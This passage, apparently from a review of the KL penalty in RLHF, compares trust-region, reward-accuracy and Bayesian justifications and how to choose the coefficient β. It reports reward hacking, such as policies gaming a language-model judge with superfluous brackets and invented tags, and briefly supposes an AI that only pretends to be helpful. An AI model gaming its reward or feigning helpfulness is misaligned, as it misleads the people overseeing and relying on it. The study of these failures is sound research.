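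The measurements fit this account. After each reset, the reward rises quickly and the gradient becomes large. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the solution becomes flatter, and the reward model predicts the gold model's preferences more accurately on the policy's own responses. Training longer between resets generally gave better results, even though the reward had already stopped rising. On this explanation, a reset helps because the policy has settled in a region where the reward model is accurate, and the new penalty keeps it near that region. The penalty acts locally here, but it helps by keeping the reward accurate.

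The proof behind the explanation assumes continuous actions, a normally distributed policy and a true reward that changes smoothly, and none of these assumptions carries over directly to text. A reward model could also have a broad peak in the wrong place. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that favoring flat solutions would not help in that case and might do harm.

Resets are not reliably better either. The table gives the share of responses that a judge preferred to reference responses. The judge was the gold reward model for summaries and GPT-4.1 nano for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

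| Task and model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

On general instructions, resets scored higher only for the smallest model, and only by half a point. A method that drops the KL penalty and directly penalizes large gradients outperformed both at every size, reaching 59.2% with the 3B model, which supports the idea that flatness matters more than the reset itself. Resets also made little difference to DPO, although the combination is called Trust Region DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

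The reset technique comes from ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning tasks. According to Ackermann and colleagues, ProRL resets the reference when the reward stagnates, because by then the penalty has grown large enough to overwhelm the reward. Resetting for this reason makes sense only if the reference penalty is not a trust region, because a penalty toward the recent policy would not keep growing as the policy moved away from the start.

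### Does the reference penalty stabilize training?

Even if the reference penalty is not a trust region, it might still steady training. The recent policy and the starting model are identical at the first update and remain close in a short run. Careful tuning of PPO could then make the reference penalty unnecessary, because limiting how much the policy changes at each update also limits how far it moves over a short run. Gao and colleagues' unpenalized policies, for instance, improved normally before they overoptimized.

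How fast the policy changes can also affect the accuracy of the reward. If researchers keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses, the policy has to change slowly enough for the reward model to stay accurate on them. A trust region would be the natural tool, since the region where the reward model is accurate moves with the policy.

The reference penalty can also counteract slow drift, which a trust region cannot. Noisy gradients push a policy in directions that have no effect on the reward, and these small movements can accumulate even when each step is limited. A penalty toward a fixed reference pulls the policy back. This could help in a long training run, but it is a separate benefit from preventing a single disastrous update.

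If the penalty helped mainly by keeping training stable, it should help whether or not the reward is easy to exploit. In an experiment that bears on this, Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a rule that checked whether the final answer was correct, and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that graded the response. Both also included some reward for correct formatting. The figures are the percentages of test problems the models solved.

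| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the rule supplied the reward, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and held the smaller one back. The penalty kept the models useful when the judge supplied the reward, whereas training without it ruined them because they learned to get high scores by adding superfluous brackets and invented tags.

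PPO's clipping can't explain why the unpenalized runs with the rule went well, because the researchers used each batch for only one update. The policy was therefore always identical to the one that had produced the samples, and the clipping never took effect. A low learning rate and a cap on the size of the gradient were apparently enough. Penalizing large gradients raised the smaller model's score with the rule to 56.2%, so its training could be improved, but the KL penalty did not improve it. The comparison is limited because the researchers did not tune β for these tasks and trained the larger model only once in each condition.

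*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) found that PPO with a reference penalty can still be very unstable. In its sweeps over training settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged with an exploding loss, and the reward rose in only 15%. The sweeps mainly varied the batch size, the learning rate and the KL coefficient, so they don't show how much the coefficient contributed to the instability. With the best settings found, PPO gave consistent results across 20 random seeds.

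Their alternative, SuperHF, drops PPO. The model writes a batch of responses, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains to imitate it, with a penalty for diverging from the starting model (here in the forward direction). Training reached its highest reward without the penalty, but the model's responses became very similar to one another. With a coefficient of 0.35, the reward leveled off slightly lower and the responses stayed almost as varied as the starting model's. The penalty therefore preserved variety but wasn't necessary for training to make progress. However, imitation is a gentler method than PPO, so there may have been little instability for a penalty to reduce.

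*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* tests a dual penalty by adding a KL penalty toward the recent policy to ordinary PPO, which already has clipping and a reference penalty. A language-model judge preferred ordinary PPO's responses to the starting model's 81% of the time. This rose to 90% with the extra penalty and was 88% when the extra penalty replaced clipping. An explicit penalty toward the recent policy can therefore replace clipping, as Colletti and Holzinger's analysis would suggest.

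The paper attributes the improvement to flexibility. Ordinary PPO confines the policy to the overlap between a region around the starting model and a region around the recent policy, and the overlap shrinks as the two policies move apart. But splitting one coefficient between two penalties also reduces the pull toward the starting model from β to αβ, by the fixed-point formula above, so some of the higher reward could come from a weaker reference penalty. That can't be the whole explanation, because the dual versions also earned more reward at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and the gap widened as that divergence grew. No version removed the clipping and relied on the reference penalty alone, which would have been the most direct test of whether that penalty can serve as a trust region.

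## Is KL-regularized training a form of Bayesian inference?

The Bayesian justification concerns where the policy should end up, whereas a trust region controls how fast it moves. The formula for the reward-tilted reference has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It is less clear whether the reward is evidence of anything in particular, or whether training gets close to the posterior.

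### From collapse to a posterior

Korbak and colleagues begin with what they call distribution collapse, in which a policy trained without the KL penalty converges on the highest-scoring response. Better exploration doesn't prevent this, since a policy that had tried every possible response would still settle on the highest-scoring one. Researchers have seen milder forms in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation, where models trained for reward wrote less fluent and less varied text. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case, in which a model trained to avoid toxic language ends up producing a single sequence that is nontoxic but nonsensical.

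The penalty changes the problem. The derivation of the optimum shows that

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π_opt)

Maximizing the penalized reward therefore means minimizing the KL divergence from π_opt, the reference policy reweighted toward high-reward responses. With the penalty, the target is a distribution over responses instead of a single best response, so a policy narrower than π_opt is suboptimal.

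Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The reward-tilted reference multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β) and rescales, so exp(r/β) has to be the likelihood. To make it one, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no "optimality variable" O, with

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

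A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this without changing the optimum. π_opt is then the distribution of the reference policy's responses conditional on O = 1. In Korbak and colleagues' example, r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, O = 1 means that the text is inoffensive, and π_opt is the reference policy's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

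The training objective also has a Bayesian interpretation. The overall probability of the evidence, P(O = 1), is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), which is Z. For any policy π,

log P(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) · [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ]

≥ Σ π(y) · log[ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ]

= E_π[r]/β − KL(π‖π_ref)

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The last line is the penalized objective divided by β. Statisticians call such a quantity an evidence lower bound, and variational inference approximates a posterior by maximizing it. The gap between the bound and log P(O = 1) is KL(π‖π_opt), so it is zero only when the policy equals the posterior.

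In the three-response example, subtracting 4 from each proxy reward gives −4 for A, −3 for B and 0 for C. At β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.018, 0.050 and 1. Their average under the reference policy is 0.0287, whose logarithm is −3.55. The untrained policy's bound is −3.70, so training can raise the bound by up to 0.15 nats. The bound reaches its maximum of −3.55 when the policy gives C 3.5% of the time, as before. The posterior is correct given the proxy reward, but the proxy's error about C makes the posterior's probability for C wrong too.

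Korbak and colleagues take the optimality variable from control as inference, a framework that Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement learning and control as probabilistic inference*. It represents an agent, its preferences and its environment in one probabilistic model, which researchers use to infer which actions are likely if the agent acts optimally. They usually set up the model so that inference gives the same answer as ordinary reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues treat the inference problem as fundamental and reinforcement learning as one way to solve it.

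### Separating the target from the method

The main practical benefit that Korbak and colleagues claim is a separation between modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, and inference, which means finding a way to sample from it. Modelling fails if the target misrepresents what people want, and inference fails if training doesn't approximate the target well.

A researcher can choose a target without turning preferences into a graded reward. If a chatbot must never curse, the target can be the reference policy with every response that contains a curse removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled. The chatbot otherwise behaves as before. Researchers can reach this target by training a policy or by filtering, which means sampling responses from the reference policy until one contains no curse. Filtering takes more computation for each response but samples from the target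 exactly, so researchers could use it to check a target before training.

Korbak and colleagues then argue that reinforcement learning isn't what makes RLHF work. They compare RLHF with generative distributional control, which also starts from a target distribution but minimizes the forward divergence, KL(target‖π). Nobody can sample from the target directly, so the method samples from the policy and weights each response by its target probability divided by its policy probability. It also allows targets that no reward for individual responses can express, such as requiring half of all generated texts to mention women.

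This method minimizes a divergence without aiming to maximize any reward, and its results are comparable to those of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimization leads to degenerate text. Korbak and colleagues call this pair of results a double dissociation and conclude that minimizing a divergence accounts for the success of RLHF.

The argument doesn't show that the benefit comes from the Bayesian part. Both successful methods build the reference policy into their target and the failing one doesn't, so staying near the reference policy by any means could explain the benefit. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, a chi-squared penalty did about as well as the KL penalty, although its optimum does not multiply the reference by exp(r/β). Early stopping matched the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' sweep. Reinforcement learning without a penalty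 doesn't always fail, either. Ackermann and colleagues' larger model learned school mathematics equally well with and without one, though those scores measured accuracy, not the variety that Korbak and colleagues want to preserve.

### Is exp(r/β) the likelihood of anything?

One can always define an event with probability exp(r/β), but conditioning on it is informative only if the event means something. It does when the reward is the log probability of being inoffensive, but not when the reward is an ordinary reward model's score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that people prefer a to b, not a probability. Even in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with a known reward, the optimum at β = 1 was not the reference policy conditioned on writing a positive review, because the reward was the classifier's log odds that a review is positive rather than the log probability.

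Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the event and work back to the reward. They let G = 1 mean that a response is good, and they want a policy that samples from the reference policy's responses conditional on G = 1. By Bayes' rule this is proportional to π_ref(y) · P(G = 1 | y). Comparing it with the reward-tilted reference shows that the reward has to be log P(G = 1 | y). They then count a response as good if people would prefer it to some standard response with score r_std. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of that, and so the reward becomes

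u(y) = log[ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r_std))) ]

This is the log-sigmoid transformation. u rises almost one for one with the original score when the score is well below the standard, and levels off toward zero above it. Suppose people would prefer one response to the standard 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At a coefficient of 1, the raw scores multiply the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about 10, relative to the reference policy, while the transformed scores multiply it by only 1.01.

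The next table applies the transformation to the three-response example, with B as the standard.

| Coefficient | Probability of C, raw scores | Probability of C, transformed scores | Average gold reward, raw | Average gold reward, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.449 | 0.436 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.7% | −0.637 | 0.578 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 68% | −2.000 | −1.033 |

Only the row for a coefficient of 1 corresponds to conditioning on a single judgment that the response is good. Wang and colleagues add the coefficient afterwards to control how strongly the reward counts. It raises the likelihood to the power of 1/coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.5 is equivalent to conditioning on two independent judges preferring the response to B, and 0.1 to conditioning on ten. With enough judges, the policy collapses onto C again.

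A real likelihood also limits how far one judgment can move the policy. If the reference policy gives a good response with probability q, conditioning on G = 1 can make a response at most 1/q times as likely, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log(1/q) nats. In the example q is 0.34, so C can become at most about three times as likely, even though the proxy wrongly predicts that people would prefer C to B 95% of the time.

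Wang and colleagues tested the transformation by training a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful or harmless. For helpfulness, the standard was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, and for harmlessness it was a reply such as "I can't answer that". The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every KL divergence, as judged by two larger models. It also reduced shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Training on the log-sigmoid with the same standard for every prompt did worse than training on the raw scores.

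These results don't require a Bayesian explanation, since capping a reward that the model can exploit might help simply by limiting that exploitation. Experiments with two goals provide more specific evidence. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the response, adding their transformed rewards gives the log probability that the response is good in both ways. Adding the raw rewards instead lets a very high score on one goal make up for a low score on the other. For example, one response might beat the standard 90% of the time on each goal, and another 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw totals are equal, but the first is 1.8 times as likely to be good on both. In the experiments, the transformed sum did better even at small KL divergences, where there was little reward hacking for a cap to prevent.

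Both versions assume that the reward model is correct. People supply only comparisons, and a fully Bayesian method would remain uncertain about which reward function produced them. Standard RLHF picks one reward function that fits the comparisons well, then conditions as if it were known. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) makes a related criticism of earlier work on reinforcement learning as inference, for agents in environments they don't fully know. The earlier work replaced the posterior probability that an action is optimal with a surrogate, and the resulting approximation can be arbitrarily poor.

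The equivalence also weakens when the outcome depends on chance outside the model, such as a user's reply or the result of a search. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The penalized objective with β = 1 gives them equal value because their average rewards are equal. Conditioning on O = 1 instead weights each action by its average exp(r), which is 2.72 for the safe action and 4.19 for the gamble. This makes the gamble 1.5 times as likely relative to the safe action as it was under the reference policy, because conditioning on success partly selects for good luck. Korbak and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a response as a complete sequence with a fixed reward.

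### How close training comes to the posterior

The posterior for a given β is unique, so two training runs with the same β should reach the same policy. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference policy. At least some of those runs must have stopped well short of the posterior.

The standard runs in their experiment with the review classifier fell below the frontier, the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence from the reference policy. The identity for the penalized objective implies that if a policy earns Δ less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, its KL divergence from that optimum, which is the posterior, is Δ/β nats. A reward shortfall of 0.5 corresponds to 0.5 nats at β = 1 but 5 nats at β = 0.1, so a policy trained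 with a small coefficient can earn nearly optimal reward and still be far from the posterior.

Ziegler and colleagues estimated the frontier from the reference policy's samples, so they could draw it only at modest KL divergences. At 20 nats, responses typical of the posterior can be so rare under the reference policy that finding one takes hundreds of millions of samples. The trained policies' reward kept rising at divergences where estimating the optimum would have taken too many samples, so the comparison doesn't show how close those policies came to the optimum.

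The posterior is hard to reach partly because a language model generates text one token at a time. To sample from the posterior, the model has to multiply the reference probability of each possible next token by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's continuations after that token, then normalize the results. When β is small, a few rare, high-scoring continuations can dominate that average, and training may never sample them.

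### Why outputs lose variety

If the penalty turns training into inference and so prevents collapse, trained models should retain much of the reference policy's variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives some support for this. In its planning tasks, diversity continuously declined without a penalty, while the penalty preserved some of it but lowered training accuracy. According to the paper, the penalty helps generalization when the starting model is already capable but can limit a weak one.

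Other researchers find severe losses of variety in reinforcement learning, but they disagree about whether the approximation method or the target causes them. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the losses to the reverse KL divergence, which lets a policy concentrate on some high-probability parts of the target and neglect others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the same diagnosis. The penalized objective can put very little pressure on a policy to cover the whole target. By the identity for the objective, a policy that reproduces half of the posterior's probability mass and omits the rest is 0.69 nats from the posterior, which lowers the objective by 0.69β. At β = 0.001, the reduction is about 0.0007 reward points, which training noise could easily hide.

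*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that the target distribution itself usually lacks variety. At β = 0.001, scoring 0.01 higher than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, compared with the reference policy. When two responses earn the same reward, as two correct answers to a mathematics problem do, the target keeps their reference odds at any β, so a valid but unusual solution remains rare compared with the usual one.

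The target distribution can be narrow even when inference is perfect. But a narrow target can't explain every loss of variety, because the exact optimum keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning policies that often settle on a few solutions although others are nearly or equally rewarded. If the rewards are exactly equal and training includes a reference penalty, such a change in the odds is an approximation error. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, researchers have reported failures of both modelling and inference.

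The KL-regularized optimum can still collapse onto one strategy, even though it gives a positive probability to every response that the reference policy might give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that these probabilities are positive, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But a positive probability can be far too small to matter. Suppose one strategy has a reference probability of 20% and earns 0.1 more reward than every other strategy. At β = 0.001, the optimum gives all the others together a probability of about 10⁻⁴³.

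Reversing the penalty's direction doesn't solve this problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) and proves that the probability of all strategies other than the best is at most

β · (1 − p) / Δ

where p is the reference probability of the best strategy and Δ is its lead in reward over the next best. In the example above, the limit is 0.001 × 0.8 / 0.1, or 0.8%. That is far more than 10⁻⁴³ but still little variety. This penalty is different from the forward divergence in distributional control. One measures the policy's distance from the reference policy, and the other measures its distance from a chosen target.

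A policy can lose entropy without losing useful variety. Suppose the reference policy gives ten answers equally often and two of them are correct. Conditioning on correctness leaves those two at 50% each. The entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.69 nats, but the correct answers are as varied as before. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes this distinction and proposes penalizing only changes in the distribution among correct responses. In the example, the ordinary KL divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats, while the KL divergence between the distributions over correct answers is zero. When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the exact posterior never changes the distribution among correct answers, so this penalty discourages departures from Bayesian conditioning without penalizing gains in accuracy.

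GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It picks a good response that the reference policy gives often and raises the rewards of rarer good responses so that the optimal policy gives them all equal probability. If one correct solution is 99 times as common as another under the reference policy, the rarer one needs an extra reward of β · log 99, or 0.46 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. MARA works by canceling the reference policy's preference among good responses. Someone who regards that policy as a genuine prior would have no reason to do this, so MARA's success is some evidence that people want a particular spread of good answers more than they want the posterior.

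### Is the posterior what people want?

Korbak and colleagues regard collapse as a failure even when the reward is perfect. Some alignment researchers disagree, arguing that if one response really is the best, a policy should choose it every time. Someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem can reward each attempt for succeeding where the earlier ones failed. On this view, staying close to web text is an indirect way to get variety, and the penalty is a hack that a more accurate reward should eventually replace.

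Korbak and colleagues give two practical reasons to keep a full distribution even for tasks such as translation, where users want only one answer. The probabilities show how uncertain the model is, and large models often estimate this well. The most probable output is also often poor, and drawing many samples and choosing the most common answer can do better. These are reasons to keep some variety in the outputs, but they don't establish that the posterior has the right amount.

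Another defense of the penalty starts from doubts about human feedback. If people can never reliably judge whether a complex answer is true, a policy that departs from existing text to maximize their approval will exploit their mistakes. A pretrained model predicts text, so one might want training only to extract a conditional prediction from it, that is, what text it would predict given that the response is good. The penalty is then essential, because a policy that collapses onto the highest-scoring responses no longer represents such a prediction. This argument is strongest for a model meant to answer questions from what people have written, and weaker for one that has to choose actions to achieve results.

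Conditioning on good text does not determine why the text is good. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 1% to text written by a helpful AI and 0.1% to text written by an AI that is pretending to be helpful, and both would write the same responses during training. Conditioning on those responses raises both probabilities by the same factor, so the pretender stays a tenth as likely as the helpful AI. The two might behave very differently on other prompts, and the reward gives no evidence about which one the model will imitate there. Kwa and colleagues' result on selecting responses above a rising threshold shows that conditioning also doesn't correct a faulty reward.

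Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is preliminary. It does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to √KL during training. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, the exact posteriors for different values of β do show this relationship, but the observed pattern comes from policies partway through training, which are not posteriors. They also say that the Bayesian perspective offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters. Bayes' rule specifies how to combine a prior with a likelihood, but β is part of the likelihood, and Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues describe it as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning". It does have a clear meaning when the reward is the log probability of a real event, since exact conditioning then requires β = 1.

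## What coefficient would each justification call for?

Only the Bayesian justification can specify a value for β before anyone runs an experiment. The other two still constrain what β should depend on, when it should change and whether it can be zero, so researchers' choices can be evidence for or against them. We need to know the units of β to interpret those choices.

### The units of β

The optimal policy depends only on the ratio r/β, and Korbak and colleagues remark that β "can be absorbed into" the reward. A published coefficient therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

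Many projects change that scale deliberately. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that dividing rewards by their standard deviation amounts to rescaling the coefficient. If the raw scores have standard deviation s, using β on the standardized scores gives the same optimum as s · β on the raw ones. A coefficient of 0.1 on standardized scores is then equivalent to 0.3 on raw scores when s is 3, and to 0.05 when s is 0.5, so two recipes that both report 0.1 could have equivalent raw-score coefficients that differ sixfold.

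Log-odds are the most informative units for reward scores. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula produces scores in these units automatically, and InstructGPT's scores stayed in log-odds because Ouyang and colleagues did not rescale them.

### A fixed coefficient or a fixed KL budget

Researchers can also choose a KL budget K and let β follow from it. To maximize the average reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K, one maximizes

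E[r] − β · ( KL(π‖π_ref) − K )

where β is a Lagrange multiplier, a price on the constraint that makes the solution use exactly the budget. At the optimum, β is the extra reward that one more nat would buy. Sweeping the coefficient traces out the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes.

If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimum has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so

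β = s / √(2K)

A KL budget of K = 2 nats corresponds to β = 0.5s, and K = 8 nats corresponds to β = 0.25s. The budget isn't measured in reward units, so you can choose it without knowing the scale of the scores.

The equivalence holds when the budget applies to the average over prompts, as in Aouad and colleagues' statement of the problem, but not when each prompt has its own limit. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on another. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy moves 0.5 nats on the first prompt and 8 on the second, for an average of 4.25 nats and an average gain in proxy reward of 4.25. Limiting each prompt to 4.25 nats gives the same average distance but an average gain of only 3.64. The fixed coefficient gives a larger gain because it puts most of the divergence where scores vary most. This is efficient if the variation reflects quality, but risky if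 the reward model is erratic on the second prompt.

The two forms also differ in practice because training stops short of the optimum, so runs with the same β can end at quite different KL divergences. To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β after each batch in some experiments:

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

where e is the relative gap between the current KL divergence and its target, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The coefficient can change by at most 2% at a time, so doubling it takes about 35 adjustments. The runs then end at similar distances from the reference policy, but each may have a different exchange rate between reward and nats.

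### Setting β by the reward model's errors

If the penalty is there to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, the right β is the one that maximizes the gold reward. Finding it takes human ratings or some other measure of quality, so under this justification β should be tuned on results.

A better reward model should call for a smaller β. In the three-response example, the reward model gives the bad response C a score of 4, and the gold reward peaks at about 0.45 near β = 1.07. If retraining on new comparisons that include C lowers its score to 2, the reward model still overrates C, but the best β drops to about 0.38 and the peak gold reward rises to 0.75. If retraining lowers C's score to its gold reward of −2, any penalty only keeps the policy from always giving B.

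Aouad and colleagues estimate how quickly β should fall as the amount of preference data grows. In their model, gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The dataset has no information about other responses, so a policy can at best choose the highest-reward response among those 2pM. The best of N normal draws beats the average by at most σ√(2 log N), and always picking one of N equally likely responses requires a KL divergence of log N nats. Divergence beyond roughly log(pM) therefore gains nothing, and they recommend a KL budget that grows in proportion to log(pM).

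Combined with the formula for β, this means that β depends only weakly on the number of comparisons. If p = 0.01 and the proxy scores are roughly normal with standard deviation s, 10,000 comparisons give a budget of about 4.6 nats and a β of 0.33s. A million comparisons give a budget of 9.2 nats and a β of 0.23s, so a hundred times as much data lowers the coefficient by less than a third.

In their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward rose roughly in proportion to √(log M), as the theory predicts, although a linear function of log M fitted almost as well. These fits describe the highest gold reward, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly.

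*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) provides a more direct check. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter one, performance held up better and was higher at a smaller β, as predicted. But the best β also depended on how quality was measured. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the responses, scores were highest at the lowest β tested, probably because the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences. Scores on school mathematics fell at the same time.

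A sweep may also miss the peak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tried five coefficients between 0.1 and 0.002 in an online version of DPO, and the smallest gave the highest gold rating, so the best value could be lower still.

A reward that had no errors and covered everything people want would need no penalty. Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment classifier did not measure coherence, which people also want.

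This justification also implies that the reference policy should produce responses like those in the reward model's training data. If researchers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, the set of responses it scores accurately changes, so they should move the reference or lower β. Ziegler and colleagues kept the original reference even in the runs where they retrained the reward model.

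### Setting β by the size of the update

On the trust-region justification, the penalty should measure divergence from the recent policy. The formula β = s/√(2K) applies again, with K as the divergence allowed in one update and s as the spread of rewards under the recent policy. For a target of 0.01 nats per update, β is about 7s, which is 28 times the coefficient for a total budget of 8 nats. The calculation assumes that each update reaches its optimum, which a few gradient steps won't do, but it shows that a coefficient suited to one purpose can be far from suitable for the other.

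The right value would change during training. As the policy improves and its responses get more similar rewards, s shrinks, and a smaller β keeps the steps the same size. A higher learning rate or noisier batches would require a larger β. PPO's adaptive penalty works this way. If clipping or a low learning rate already keeps the updates small, β can be zero.

Since a trust region mainly affects the speed of training, the coefficient should have little effect on where training ends. Two runs with different coefficients might differ after a thousand updates, but the gap should close as training continues, unless they settle in different local optima.

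### Setting β by what the reward means

On the Bayesian justification, β depends on how strongly the reward counts as evidence about a response, and it is 1 when the reward is a log probability. Korbak and colleagues absorb any other value into the reward, which is harmless in a proof but matters when choosing a coefficient. The Bayesian account explains the form of the penalty, but it predicts the penalty's strength only if the reward has a fixed meaning, because otherwise one can rescale the reward freely.

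*RLVF* (2024) trains models on written feedback with a reward that gives β an exact meaning. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under a model that follows the feedback to its probability under the reference policy. The optimum weights the reference policy by this ratio raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the optimum is therefore the model that follows the feedback, and at smaller values it overshoots that model.

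β = 1 has a similar meaning for scores from an ordinary reward model, although these are not log probabilities. If two responses' scores differ by Δ, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by exp(Δ/β). At β = 1, this factor equals the odds that a human prefers the higher-scoring response.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, also arrive at a coefficient of 1, though they don't regard the reference policy as a prior worth keeping. They want the probability of each response to match people's preference for it. The KL-penalized optimum does this only if β is 1 and all responses are equally likely under the reference policy. If 70% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference is neutral between them, the optimal policy gives that response 70% of the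 time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. Their method replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1, applied to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy.

Coefficients used in practice can be much smaller. Ouyang and colleagues got their best human ratings with β between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor ratings with β at 0 and at 2. A score gap of 1 corresponds to human preference odds of only 2.7 to 1, but at β = 0.02 it multiplies the reference odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is like counting the same evidence fifty times.

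The same calculation shows how little the prior matters when β is small. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) observes that a rare behavior overtakes a common one when its lead in reward, divided by β, makes up for its lower prior probability. At β = 1, a response a million times rarer than its rival under the reference policy needs a lead of 13.8, which means people prefer it 999,999 times out of a million. At β = 0.02, it needs a lead of only 0.28, which means people prefer it 57% of the time.

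These figures describe the optimum, which training does not reach. If scores under the reference policy are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at β = 0.05 would be 200 nats from the reference policy, but the policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained with that coefficient ended at 19 nats. An optimum at 19 nats would require a coefficient of about 0.16, which means counting the evidence about six times. Early stopping may therefore undo much of the overcounting, but then the number of updates limits how far the policy moves, which β is supposed to do.

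Poor calibration could justify some departure from a coefficient of 1. Xiao and colleagues suggest that when the reward model is imperfect, r/β may be closer to the true reward than r is. If an overfitted model predicts a 95% preference where the true figure is 73%, the reward gap between the two responses is 3 instead of 1, and dividing by β = 3 corrects it. Researchers could find this value by checking the reward model against comparisons it hasn't seen, without training a policy. A coefficient of 0.02 would be justified only if the reward model were extremely underconfident, for example predicting a 51% preference where people prefer the response 88% of the time.

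In the Bayesian justification, the reference policy is the prior, so it should stay fixed while the model trains on the evidence. Resetting it to the trained model and training again on the same reward counts the evidence twice, although resetting it before training on new evidence would be an ordinary Bayesian update. The penalty should remain even when the reward is perfect, because accurate evidence still has to be combined with a prior.

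### Can tempering justify a small coefficient?

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that statisticians often depart from the standard rule. In generalized, or tempered, Bayesian inference they raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. The reward-tilted reference has this form with η = 1/β.

The theory also needs η because a loss function has no natural scale. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that multiplying a loss by a constant leaves its minimum in the same place, so something else has to determine how strongly the loss counts against the prior. The same is true of a reward. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) argues that η should be chosen by an outside criterion, such as the accuracy of predictions on test data, and not by Bayesian inference itself. On this view,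 tuning β on results is acceptable.

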